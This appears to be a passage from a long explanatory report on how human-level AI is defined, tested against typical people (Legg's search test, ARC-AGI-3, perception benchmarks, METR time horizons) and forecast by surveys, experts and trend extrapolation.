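Requiring every faculty to reach the median is too strict, because most people would fail. It would make more sense to require every faculty to be above the level at which people begin to have trouble with everyday tasks. That level is probably well below the median, and it may differ between faculties.

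### Legg's search for a failure

Legg's own test is stricter and doesn't use percentiles. As he described it to Fry in 2025, the system first has to pass a large set of tasks that people can typically do. A team then spends months looking for any other such task that it fails. Legg would accept the system as minimal AGI, for practical purposes, only if the team finds none.

This matches his definition better than any score does, because one real gap is enough to fail. A long search without a failure would also be good evidence. If the team picked tasks at random and the system passed 3,000 in a row, they could be 95% confident that it fails fewer than one such task in 1,000. In practice they would target suspected weaknesses, so finding no failures would be even stronger evidence. For example, Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, describe an engineer who enlarged some visual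 puzzles without changing their logic. The models did much worse, although a person would hardly notice the difference.

The team would need a rule for occasional mistakes. Most people can add up a restaurant bill but sometimes get one wrong, and a system shouldn't fail the whole test for doing the same. A fair test would repeat the task many times and compare the system's failure rate with people's. The team would also have to say what share of people must be able to do something before it counts as typical. If the threshold is 51%, the system has to do many things that almost half of people can't, while at 95% it could pass despite being worse than most people at many tasks.

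A three-month search also can't include a task that takes a year, such as learning a job well enough to train one's successor. Legg's list of weaknesses suggests that learning over long periods might be one of the last abilities AI gains. If it is, the search would be least able to test the ability that matters most for judging whether a system matches typical people.

### Unfamiliar games

Nobody has run Legg's test or Burnell and colleagues' procedure in full, so the evidence on current systems comes from narrower tests. The best recent comparison with ordinary people is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 simple computer games with no stated rules or goals.

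The human testers in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* were 458 members of the public, of various ages, occupations, incomes and levels of education, who came to a testing centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize did not choose them for their skill at puzzles. Each person saw a game only once and had a single attempt at it.

For each level of a game, ARC Prize compares the number of actions the AI takes with the median among people who completed that level. A score of 100% means the AI completed every level in about as many actions as the median, or fewer. The benchmark originally used the second-best player as its standard, but one lucky choice early in a game could make that standard nearly impossible to match.

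AI scores rose quickly in 2026. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. By December, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2%, the highest score with ARC Prize's standard harness. The harness is the software between the model and the test, and it can change the score a lot. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a harness adapted to it and 70.3% with the standard one. For Gemini 4 Argon, the two scores were 97.5% and 49.8%.

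The main difference is what the model can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness at the time deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record of play grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarize older material instead. With both changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

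ARC Prize now reports results from both kinds of harness but defends the standard one. It treats every company's model alike, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games using only the notes it chooses to write. That is a good reason to use it to compare models with each other, but OpenAI has the better argument about comparing a model with a person, despite its obvious interest in a higher score. People remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so a test that prevents the AI from doing the same puts it under different conditions.

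Comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead. In September, many reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%, from the adapted harness, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, from the standard one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that the site's own coverage made this mistake, and that the correct comparison is Astra's 62.7% with the standard harness against Sol's 7.8%.

### How typical people did on the same games

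ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games. This is true in that at least two testers solved each one, but it doesn't mean that a typical tester could. In ARC Prize's data for the 25 public games, people solved the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. Only ten of the 25 games were solved by at least half of the people who tried them. By Legg's standard, the other fifteen might not count as things people can typically do.

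A tester who gets stuck on a level earns nothing for the levels after it, so the average human score is also far below 100%. OpenAI estimated it at 48% on the public games. By that estimate, GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 38.3% in July was about four fifths of the average tester's. Treating 100% as the human level would understate this as less than two fifths.

The best systems have since done much better than the average tester. With the adapted harness, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. Even the 81.2% score with the standard harness is far above the human estimate of 48%, although the score comes from games that ARC Prize keeps partly private and the estimate comes from the public games. The private games are probably no easier, since GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on them than on the public ones.

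How much this shows about other abilities is much less certain, because high scores on one test of unfamiliar problems did not carry over to another. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 in July, when its score on the games was 7.8%. In November, Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the puzzles and 2.55% on the games.

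The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike a lot of ordinary work. ARC Prize has said it does not regard GPT-6 Astra as AGI. Faisal reports that ARC Prize's next test, planned for early 2027, will require new ideas. That is closer to extraordinary performance than to typical performance.

### Seeing, watching and using a computer

The comparisons with people on perception and video are older. Khoja and Hiscott collected several in October 2025, when GPT-5 was one of the newest models. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o from May 2024 scored 43.8%, GPT-5 scored 70.8%, and people averaged 88.9%. On MindCube, which tests whether a system can keep track of where things are as it moves around, GPT-4o scored 38.8% and GPT-5 scored 59.7%, still below the human average.

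Models did worse on video. IntPhys 2 tests whether they can tell if the events in short videos are physically possible, and the best models did only slightly better than guessing.

The models' weakness seemed to be in interpreting images more than in reasoning. They did worse than most people on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test that involves completing patterns of shapes. When the testers described the same shapes in words, the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. A text-only comparison would have missed this gap.

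These results are more than a year old, and the gaps may have closed. If the SPACE score had kept rising at its earlier rate of 27 points in 15 months, it would have reached the human average by about June 2026. Someone would have to repeat the tests on current models to check. Khoja and Hiscott also give the human averages without describing the people tested, so even if a model scored above 88.9%, we wouldn't know what kind of people it had scored higher than.

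The evidence is thinner for computer use. Khoja and Hiscott reported that GPT-5 was slower than people at some computer tasks, and *A Definition of AGI* gave it a score of zero for moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately. According to OpenAI, by July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol could operate a computer well enough to beat the video game Slay the Spire. But beating one game is weak evidence of ability at ordinary office work, and OpenAI gives no human results for the game.

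| Test | Date | People | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPACE (spatial reasoning, part of the test) | October 2025 | 88.9% (average; group not described) | GPT-5: 70.8% |
| MindCube (spatial memory) | October 2025 | Average above GPT-5 | GPT-5: 59.7% |
| IntPhys 2 (video) | October 2025 | No score given | Best models: slightly better than guessing |
| ARC-AGI-3, public games | July 2026 | About 48% (average tester, San Francisco) | GPT-5.6 Sol: 13.3% official harness, 38.3% OpenAI's |
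| ARC-AGI-3, partly private games | September 2026 | 100% = median action count of those who completed each level | GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% standard, 99.9% adapted |
| ARC-AGI-3 | December 2026 | Same standard | GPT-6.2 Astra: 70.3% standard, 100% adapted |

### How the choice of people changes the result

The San Francisco testers were more varied than the students or colleagues a researcher might recruit, but ARC Prize did not balance them to represent any population. They lived near one expensive city and were free to attend a 90-minute session. It isn't obvious whether that made them better or worse at the games than American adults in general.

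The groups were also small, with about ten people trying most of the public games. If five out of ten people solve a game, the share of similar people who could solve it might plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 76%. Ten testers are enough to show that a game is solvable, which is what ARC Prize mainly wanted to know, but far too few to show whether most people can solve it. ARC Prize also revised or removed games that were too hard for its testers, so at least some people can solve every game in the test. It did not remove games for being too hard for AI.

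Money and time affect people's performance more than machines'. ARC Prize reports a base payment of about $130 in one account and $115 in another, plus $5 for each game solved. A tester who solved all nine games in a typical session would earn $45 more than one who solved none. That gives testers a reason to try, but perhaps not to struggle for long with a frustrating game. Nine games in 90 minutes also leaves only ten minutes per game on average. With a whole afternoon and a larger prize, people would probably have solved more than 42%.

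A time limit can also count against the AI. If a test gave everyone ten minutes per task, a system that needed 40 would fail, whatever its other abilities. Testers should therefore report how long the people and the AI took, and ideally give scores at more than one time limit.

### Tools and leaked answers

In a further experiment, ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra write and run its own programs while it played. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict where the guards would go. The human testers couldn't run code and didn't even have a scratch pad. ARC Prize rightly describes the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. It would be fair to compare them with the scores of people who had the same tools, but many typical adults can't program, so the tools would help them little.

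Leaked test items favour the AI more directly. A person at the testing centre had never seen the games, whereas a model may have trained on a test's questions or on very similar ones. Language models receive ARC's visual puzzles as grids of numbers, where each number stands for a colour. *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025) reports that models used the correct colours for the numbers without being told them. This suggests that they had trained on ARC data, though it doesn't show how much that raised their scores.

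A model that has already seen the answers to a modest share of a test can outscore the average person even if it is worse at solving new problems. Suppose the model can solve 40% of new problems and the average person can solve 50%. If the model has seen the answers to 30% of the test, it gets all of those right and 40% of the remaining 70%, for a score of 30% + 28% = 58%.

Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest checking whether a model has only memorized the answers by rephrasing the questions or asking different ones that test the same ability. If it has, it should then do much worse. Keeping the questions private helps too, but testing a company's model usually means sending them to that company's computers. For a test that someone will use to declare AGI, it would be safest to write new questions after the system is finished and give them to people and the system in the same week.

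## What do forecasters now say, and why do their dates differ?

Forecasters' dates for human-level AI range from next year to the next century. Forecasters have no shared test of whether a system matches typical people, so they set their own standards, most of which require more than typical performance.

Some of the best-known dates come from AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports AI Impacts' October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at one of six leading venues. Of these, 1,714 answered a question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and 774 answered one about the full automation of labour.

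The Forecasting Research Institute runs a newer survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. Its experts are AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists. The institute also surveys the general public and superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) says the project was started because there had been little systematic work on the full range of expert and public views. The panel's AGI dates come from its eighth wave, in April and May 2026, and appear in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

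Anyone can enter a forecast on the website Metaculus. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports that the site's median date for the first general AI system moved from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025.

Individuals and small groups have also changed their dates recently. During 2026, Demis Hassabis shortened his AGI timeline from 3–5 years to 2–3 years, according to *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years* (Hunt, 2026). The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028 (Croxton, 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’*). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives new dates from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario "AI 2027". *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists further revisions, including one by Dwarkesh Patel.

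Two more forecasts in the table come from the blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, and from Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. A commenter quotes Amodei's forecast in a discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030*.

| Who | When | What has to happen | Probability and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human ones | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
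| Shane Legg | December 2025 | Minimal AGI: everything cognitive that people can typically do | 50% by 2028 |
| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | The full cognitive range of the human brain | In two to three years, so about 2028–29 |
| Dario Amodei | February 2025 | A "country of geniuses" | Possibly by 2026 or 2027, almost certainly by 2030 |
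| Dwarkesh Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence | Expected by 2030 |
| Metaculus users | June 2025 | The first general AI system | 50% by 2033 |
| Scott Alexander | – | AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | HLMI: machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Better than 90th-percentile professionals at 90% of non-physical tasks, at up to five times the cost | 80% before 2100; if so, 50% by 2047 |
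| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Full automation of labour: machines do every occupation better and more cheaply | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 |

These forecasters disagree about more than definitions, because the hardest standards don't have the latest dates. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, while Alexander gives only a 50% chance that by 2034 AI will be able to do most knowledge work, which a superintelligent system could presumably do easily.

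### Which forecasts concern typical performance

Legg's is the only forecast in the table with typical human performance as its target. Alexander's target is fairly close, because an ordinary employee's work is good enough for most jobs. But a system could meet it while failing at the other 10% of jobs, or at ordinary things that nobody gets paid to do.

The other standards are higher. An AI system that only matched the median accountant at accounting would not count as HLMI, because it would have to do better. HLMI also covers physical tasks such as plumbing, which Legg leaves out. The Metaculus question also requires a physical ability, assembling a model car. LEAP's standard corresponds to the Expert level of Morris and colleagues, one level above Competent.

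Amodei has given forecasts at two levels. In 2023 he told Patel that within two or three years (by 2026 at the latest) a model might seem like "a generally well educated human" in a conversation of about an hour. His "country of geniuses" is a much later stage. An hour's conversation also tests far less than Legg's definition requires, leaving out learning a job, operating a computer and nearly everything else that takes longer than an hour. A report that Amodei expects "human-level AI" by a certain year could refer to either forecast.

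*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, gives the wrong definition of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for the 2023 survey. It describes HLMI as AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The survey set a much higher standard, which was AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The review's wording comes from an older survey, described in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). Both surveys use the term HLMI, so the mistake is easy to make. But it turns 50% by 2047 into a forecast about typical performance, which the researchers in 2023 never gave. Their date for typical performance would presumably have been earlier.

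### Why LEAP's "median 2050" is not an even chance by 2050

Under LEAP's definition, an AGI system must be commercially available and cost at most five times as much to run as human labour. It must also outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation.

Suppose an insurance claims handler has 20 such tasks and earns $30 an hour. The system has to do better than 90% of claims handlers on at least 18 of the tasks, and it may cost up to $150 to do what she does in an hour. Because the rule applies to every occupation, a system that met the standard on only 17 of 20 tasks in one occupation would not be AGI, even if it qualified in all the others.

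The panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of them would agree that such a system exists. They then gave their dates on the assumption that this happens. The median expert put the probability at 80%, and the dates of 2039, 2050 and 2065 all depend on that assumption. To get the overall chance by a given year, one has to multiply:

chance of AGI by a year = chance before 2100 × chance by that year, if it comes before 2100

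| By the end of | If AGI comes before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 0.8 × 25% = 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 0.8 × 50% = 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 0.8 × 75% = 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the figure in the middle column is 62.5%, because 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. Since 62.5% is halfway between 50% and 75%, the year is roughly halfway between 2050 and 2065, or about 2057. For superforecasters, the same multiplication gives an overall chance of about 40% by 2047.

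Both the Forecasting Research Institute's own heading and Lee's summary omit the 80% condition. The heading gives a median forecast that AGI "will occur by 2050", and Lee's summary also gives 2050.

Multiplying medians is only approximate, because the expert with the median probability may not be the one with the median date. Here is an invented panel of three:

| Expert | AGI before 2100 | If so, by 2050 | Overall chance by 2050 |
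|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| B | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| C | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 18% |

The product of the first two medians is 40%, but the median of the overall chances is 18%. The error disappears if experts who think AGI more likely always expect it sooner. Real panellists probably come closer to this pattern than these three do, so 40% is a reasonable estimate.

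### Similar questions with answers 69 years apart

In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of the full automation of labour by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation too. The second date should therefore be at most slightly later than the first.

AI Impacts randomly assigned each researcher one of the two questions, so no one gave contradictory answers, but the two groups should have had similar opinions on average. Earlier surveys also found a gap. The dates were 2061 and 2136 in the 2016 survey, and 2060 and 2164 in the 2022 survey.

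Grace and colleagues do not know the reason, but they point to two differences between the questions. They told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption only when asking about HLMI. And before asking for a date for all labour, they asked for dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then for an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. In the 2024 preprint of the same study, Grace, Stewart and colleagues add that people may have thought about physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about HLMI. People may also have given the date when employers would use the machines, although they were told not to.

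Thinking of particular occupations seems a likely cause of the gap between the two dates. Forecasters can easily agree that machines will do "every task" by 2047 without picturing a surgeon, but it is harder to say that no surgeon will be better or cheaper than a machine. The later date, 2116, isn't necessarily more accurate, because someone who imagines the hardest case may also underestimate how much can change in 25 years.

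A smaller change in wording also made a big difference. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), half of the participants gave the number of years until HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and their answers put the 50% point in 2040. The other half gave the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years, and their answers put the 50% point in 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two, so it depends partly on the decision to give them equal weight.

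This 17-year difference is larger than the 13 years by which the HLMI date moved between 2022 and 2023. The move is still good evidence that opinions changed, because AI Impacts used both versions of the question each time, and even the later answer, 34 years, was sooner than the combined 2022 date. The change was also sudden, since the date had been 2061 in 2016 and 2060 in 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which put a similar question to 296 researchers in 2019, also found 2060. Comparisons between years are therefore more trustworthy than any single date from these surveys.

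Forecasts have since continued to move earlier. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which reports on the 2024 survey, sums up the results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". People still usually quote the dates given in 2023, but these are probably later than researchers now expect.

Surveys also differ in how they combine answers. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, while LEAP reports medians. Suppose nine out of ten researchers give no chance of HLMI by 2027 and the tenth is certain of it. The average is 10%, but the median is zero. The survey's "10% by 2027" could therefore come largely from a minority who thought HLMI quite likely by then, even if a typical researcher gave it less than a one-in-ten chance.

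### Ability, price and actual use

Suppose a system can do everything a paralegal does, as well as a good one, but costs 12 times as much. It would count as able to do the job in Alexander's forecast, but not in LEAP, where the limit is five times the human cost. It also wouldn't count as HLMI, which has to be cheaper than a person. Forecasters who agree about what AI will be able to do can still give different dates if they disagree about its price.

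All of these forecasts could come true without employers replacing anyone. The HLMI question ends with the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", and LEAP requires only that the system be on sale. A law firm might take years to change its procedures after a suitable system appears, so a forecast of when paralegals will lose their jobs should usually be later than a forecast of when AI could do their work.

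LEAP's experts also forecast AI's effect on society, using a scale by the statistician Nate Silver that ranks technologies from trivial to epoch-making. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9, and the rise of humans at 10. On average, the experts gave AI a 24% chance of being at level 9 by 2040 and an 11% chance of being at level 10. That is a 35% chance of level 9 or higher, compared with an implied chance of about 20% that AGI exists by 2039.

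This difference may arise partly because the 35% is an average and the 20% comes from medians. But the difference also suggests that many of the experts think AI could change society as much as agriculture did without meeting LEAP's definition of AGI. Those views would be consistent, because a system that transformed most occupations would still fail the definition if it fell short in one of them. A late date for LEAP's AGI is therefore weak evidence that its experts expect little to happen before then.

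### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

AI Impacts tries to reach ordinary researchers rather than people with a special interest in AGI. It wrote to every author it could contact, described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and paid participants $50. Only 15% of those it reached took part. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, reports that people who did their undergraduate degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond. This group expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than the others, so equal response rates would have made the survey's date slightly earlier.

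These researchers know how AI works, but most have not studied when it will reach a given level of performance. Only about 10% said they had taken a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Grace considers the survey's results rough estimates, not highly reliable forecasts.

Other groups follow the question closely. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in 2023 Samotsvety, a team of especially successful forecasters, put the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 28%. Its members had engaged much more deeply with AI than most superforecasters, but they had also come together partly because of an interest in AI. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to spend years studying it, so the early dates of a group like this may partly reflect what its members already believed. 80,000 Hours adds that skill at predicting current events over the next year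 or so may not carry over to a completely new technology decades away.

Company leaders have the clearest conflict of interest. Investors and engineers who believe that AGI is two years away have a reason to fund or join the companies building it. Hassabis and Amodei also see unreleased systems and internal results, so their early dates could come from better information, self-interest or both. Many of their employees are in the same position. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Academics were more sceptical than staff at the leading companies about explosive growth in AI's abilities, but the interviews can't show which group was better placed to judge.

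The leaders' forecasts are still worth considering. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that the leaders had been only a little too optimistic over the previous 18 months, while most other forecasters had expected too little progress.

Sceptics are probably underrepresented in tables like the one above. Mowshowitz's round-up has a section headed "There Are Many Skeptics", but someone who thinks that AGI is far away, or that the term is too vague to forecast, has little reason to publish a year for it. LEAP represents sceptics better because its panellists can give a low probability of AGI this century. Its median forecast is an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 under its rules, which leaves a 20% chance that AGI does not arrive by then.

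### When they answered

Some of the forecasts are also out of date. The researchers answered in October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. LEAP's eighth wave closed on 11 May 2026, six months before METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. The AI Futures Project and several others brought their dates forward in response, so part of the gap between their dates and LEAP's may come from news that LEAP's panellists hadn't seen.

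The panel's forecasts might move much less, however. 264 experts and superforecasters answered the question about AI's effects on society twice between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. The experts' average forecast for 2040 rose only from 7.86 to 8.06 on Silver's scale, although AI improved a lot in that time. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

### Disagreement that remains under one definition

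Even when experts answer the same question at the same time, their answers differ widely. In 2025 LEAP asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. This is a much clearer event than AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

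Researchers may not realize how much they disagree. In the 2023 survey, 671 of them compared their own view of when HLMI would arrive with that of a typical AI researcher. Only 10% said the two differed "a lot", and 44% said "not much", although the group's dates varied widely.

Different definitions appear to explain only part of the disagreement between Legg and LEAP's experts. Legg's date for minimal AGI is 2028, and he puts full AGI three to six years later, between 2031 and 2034. Full AGI demands more ability than LEAP's 90th percentile, so if Legg is right, a system should be able to meet LEAP's standard of performance by about 2034 at the latest. LEAP's experts don't reach an overall chance of 50% until about 2057.

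That leaves a gap of more than 20 years. LEAP's limit on cost could explain some of it, as could the time the panel might take to agree that AGI exists. The forecasts' dates can't explain it, because the panellists answered several months after Legg and had seen more progress. Most of the gap probably comes from disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

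## How are the dates worked out?

Forecasters who disagree about how fast AI will improve often work out their dates in different ways. Some pool expert opinions, and some start from how long comparable goals have taken. Others extend a measured trend, or model what happens once AI speeds up AI research.

### Pooling expert opinions

In AI Impacts' survey, each researcher gave three answers, such as a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within five years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each researcher's answers, then averaged the curves to get the survey's dates.

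*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers with different choices. Adamczewski's first objection was that Grace and colleagues used a gamma distribution, which has only two adjustable numbers and so usually can't pass through three points. One researcher gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave more than 99.9%, which changes the odds from 9 to 1 to roughly 7,000 to 1. Adamczewski used curves that pass through all three points. This hardly changed the pooled dates, because most of the original fits were acceptable.

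Two other choices mattered much more. He combined the answers about tasks (HLMI) with those about occupations (full automation of labour), because the two questions are nearly equivalent. He also took the median of the curves in each year instead of the average.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks only, average | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
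| Occupations only, average | 2051 | 2110 (published as 2116) | 2843 |
| Both, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Combining the researchers' answers with the median instead of the average moves the headline date from 2047 to 2073. Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is better. He chose it because it gives the same result whether it is taken over the probabilities or the years. The geometric mean of the odds would give extreme answers more weight. For two forecasts of 0.1% and 10%, it gives about 1%, while the ordinary average gives about 5%. But many researchers answered 0% or 100%, and a single answer like that would decide the result whatever the others said.

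He would prefer people to report the range of opinion as well. For example, the middle half of the researchers put the chance by 2048 at anywhere from 1% to 60%.

Pooling forecasts works well when people know something about the question and some guess too early while others guess too late, because their errors then cancel. It can't remove an error that most of them share. It also depends on each person having a stable opinion, which is doubtful when rewording the question moves the group's date by decades.

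### Starting from base rates

Davidson's "semi-informative priors" are set without using opinions about AI. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, he imagines someone who went into isolation when AI research began in 1956. Each year she hears how many researchers and how much computing power the field has, and that AGI has not arrived. She then has to estimate the chance that it will arrive the next year.

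The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for questions like this, which Davidson generalized. If each year counts as one attempt, and all N attempts so far have failed, then:

chance of success next year = 1 / (N + m)

Here 1/m is the chance she would have given to the first year. Laplace's own rule sets m at 2, which would have meant a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. Davidson thought this absurd for such an ambitious goal, so he chose m by looking at comparable cases.

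Ambitious scientific projects sometimes succeed within a few decades. Physicists didn't know about the strong nuclear force in 1930, but had built an atom bomb by 1945. Davidson therefore wanted at least a 5% chance of AGI within the first 50 years, which puts m at about 1,000 or less. Technologies that transform all of society are much rarer, and he counted only two, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. After adjusting for faster technological progress in modern times, he wanted m to be at least 100, and he preferred a value of 300.

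To get the chance over several years, one multiplies the yearly chances of failure. Most of the terms cancel:

chance of no AGI in the next n years = (N + m − 1) / (N + m + n − 1)

At the end of 2020, N was 64. With m = 100, the chance of no AGI in the 16 years to 2036 was 163/179, or 91%, so the chance of AGI was 9%. The last column below shows the same calculation for the five years from 2027, with N = 70.

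| Chance given to the first year | AGI in 2021–2036 | AGI in 2027–2031 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 6.6% |
| 1/100 | 9% | 2.9% |
| 1/300 | 4% | 1.3% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 0.5% |

Davidson then allowed for the field's rapid growth by counting more than one attempt a year. His central estimate for 2036 rises from 4% to 8% if each 4% increase in the number of researchers counts as an attempt, and to 15% if each 20% increase in computing power does. His overall figures were 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

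The choice of m is subjective, as Davidson says, but the bigger weakness is that the result doesn't depend on how capable current AI is. The method would give the same answer whether the best system was Siri or GPT-6.2 Astra. It is therefore a poor five-year forecast, though still a useful starting point. To move from 1.3% to 50%, a forecaster needs evidence that is about 74 times as likely if AGI is coming by 2031 as if it isn't. Progress since 2020 may well be evidence that strong, but the forecaster should be able to explain why.

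### Extending a trend

Forecasters most often extend the trend in METR's time horizon, a measure introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR rates the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. If a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR predicts that it will succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. The model itself usually finishes them several times faster.

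METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times the successful attempts. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a logistic curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The model's 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success, and its 80% horizon is the time at which the chance is 80%.

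The 50% horizons below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), except the last, which Cotra reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
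| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. METR's January 2026 update found faster growth, with a doubling every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Part of the difference came from a change in the set of tasks. The older set gave a doubling time of 165 days for the period since 2023.

The measurements have become less precise as models have improved. Of the 31 tasks in the January set that take people eight hours or more, METR had human times for only five and estimated the rest. In May 2026 it warned that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains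 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

A forecaster needs a starting point, a target and a doubling time to turn the trend into a date. In May 2026 the longest horizon at 80% success was about 3.1 hours. If the target is a working month, or 167 hours, the horizon has to become 167 / 3.1 = 54 times as long, which takes log₂(54) = 5.75 doublings.

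| Doubling time | Time needed | Target reached |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 17 months | October 2027 |
| 4 months | 23 months | April 2028 |
| 7 months | 40 months | September 2029 |

An error in the starting point has a fairly small effect on the date. If the true horizon in May was only half as long, the target is reached one doubling later, which is four months at the middle rate. Raising the target from a working month to a working year adds 3.6 doublings, or 14 months if each doubling takes four months and 25 if each takes seven.

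The uncertainty about a single model can still be large. METR's range for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, covers 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the four-month rate. Checking the forecast will also be expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people do each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would easily cost over a million dollars. With 167-hour tasks, this would cost more than five million.

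### Why a month of software work isn't typical performance

Reaching 167 hours wouldn't show that a system had become minimal AGI, though it would be an extraordinary achievement in software. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes sharing METR's chart as if it meant AI would soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR itself gives several reasons not to read the chart that way.

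Its standard tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can score. The people it times know little about the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours. Someone who has worked on the same code for years might need only 20 minutes. Models do worse on messier tasks, and even worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

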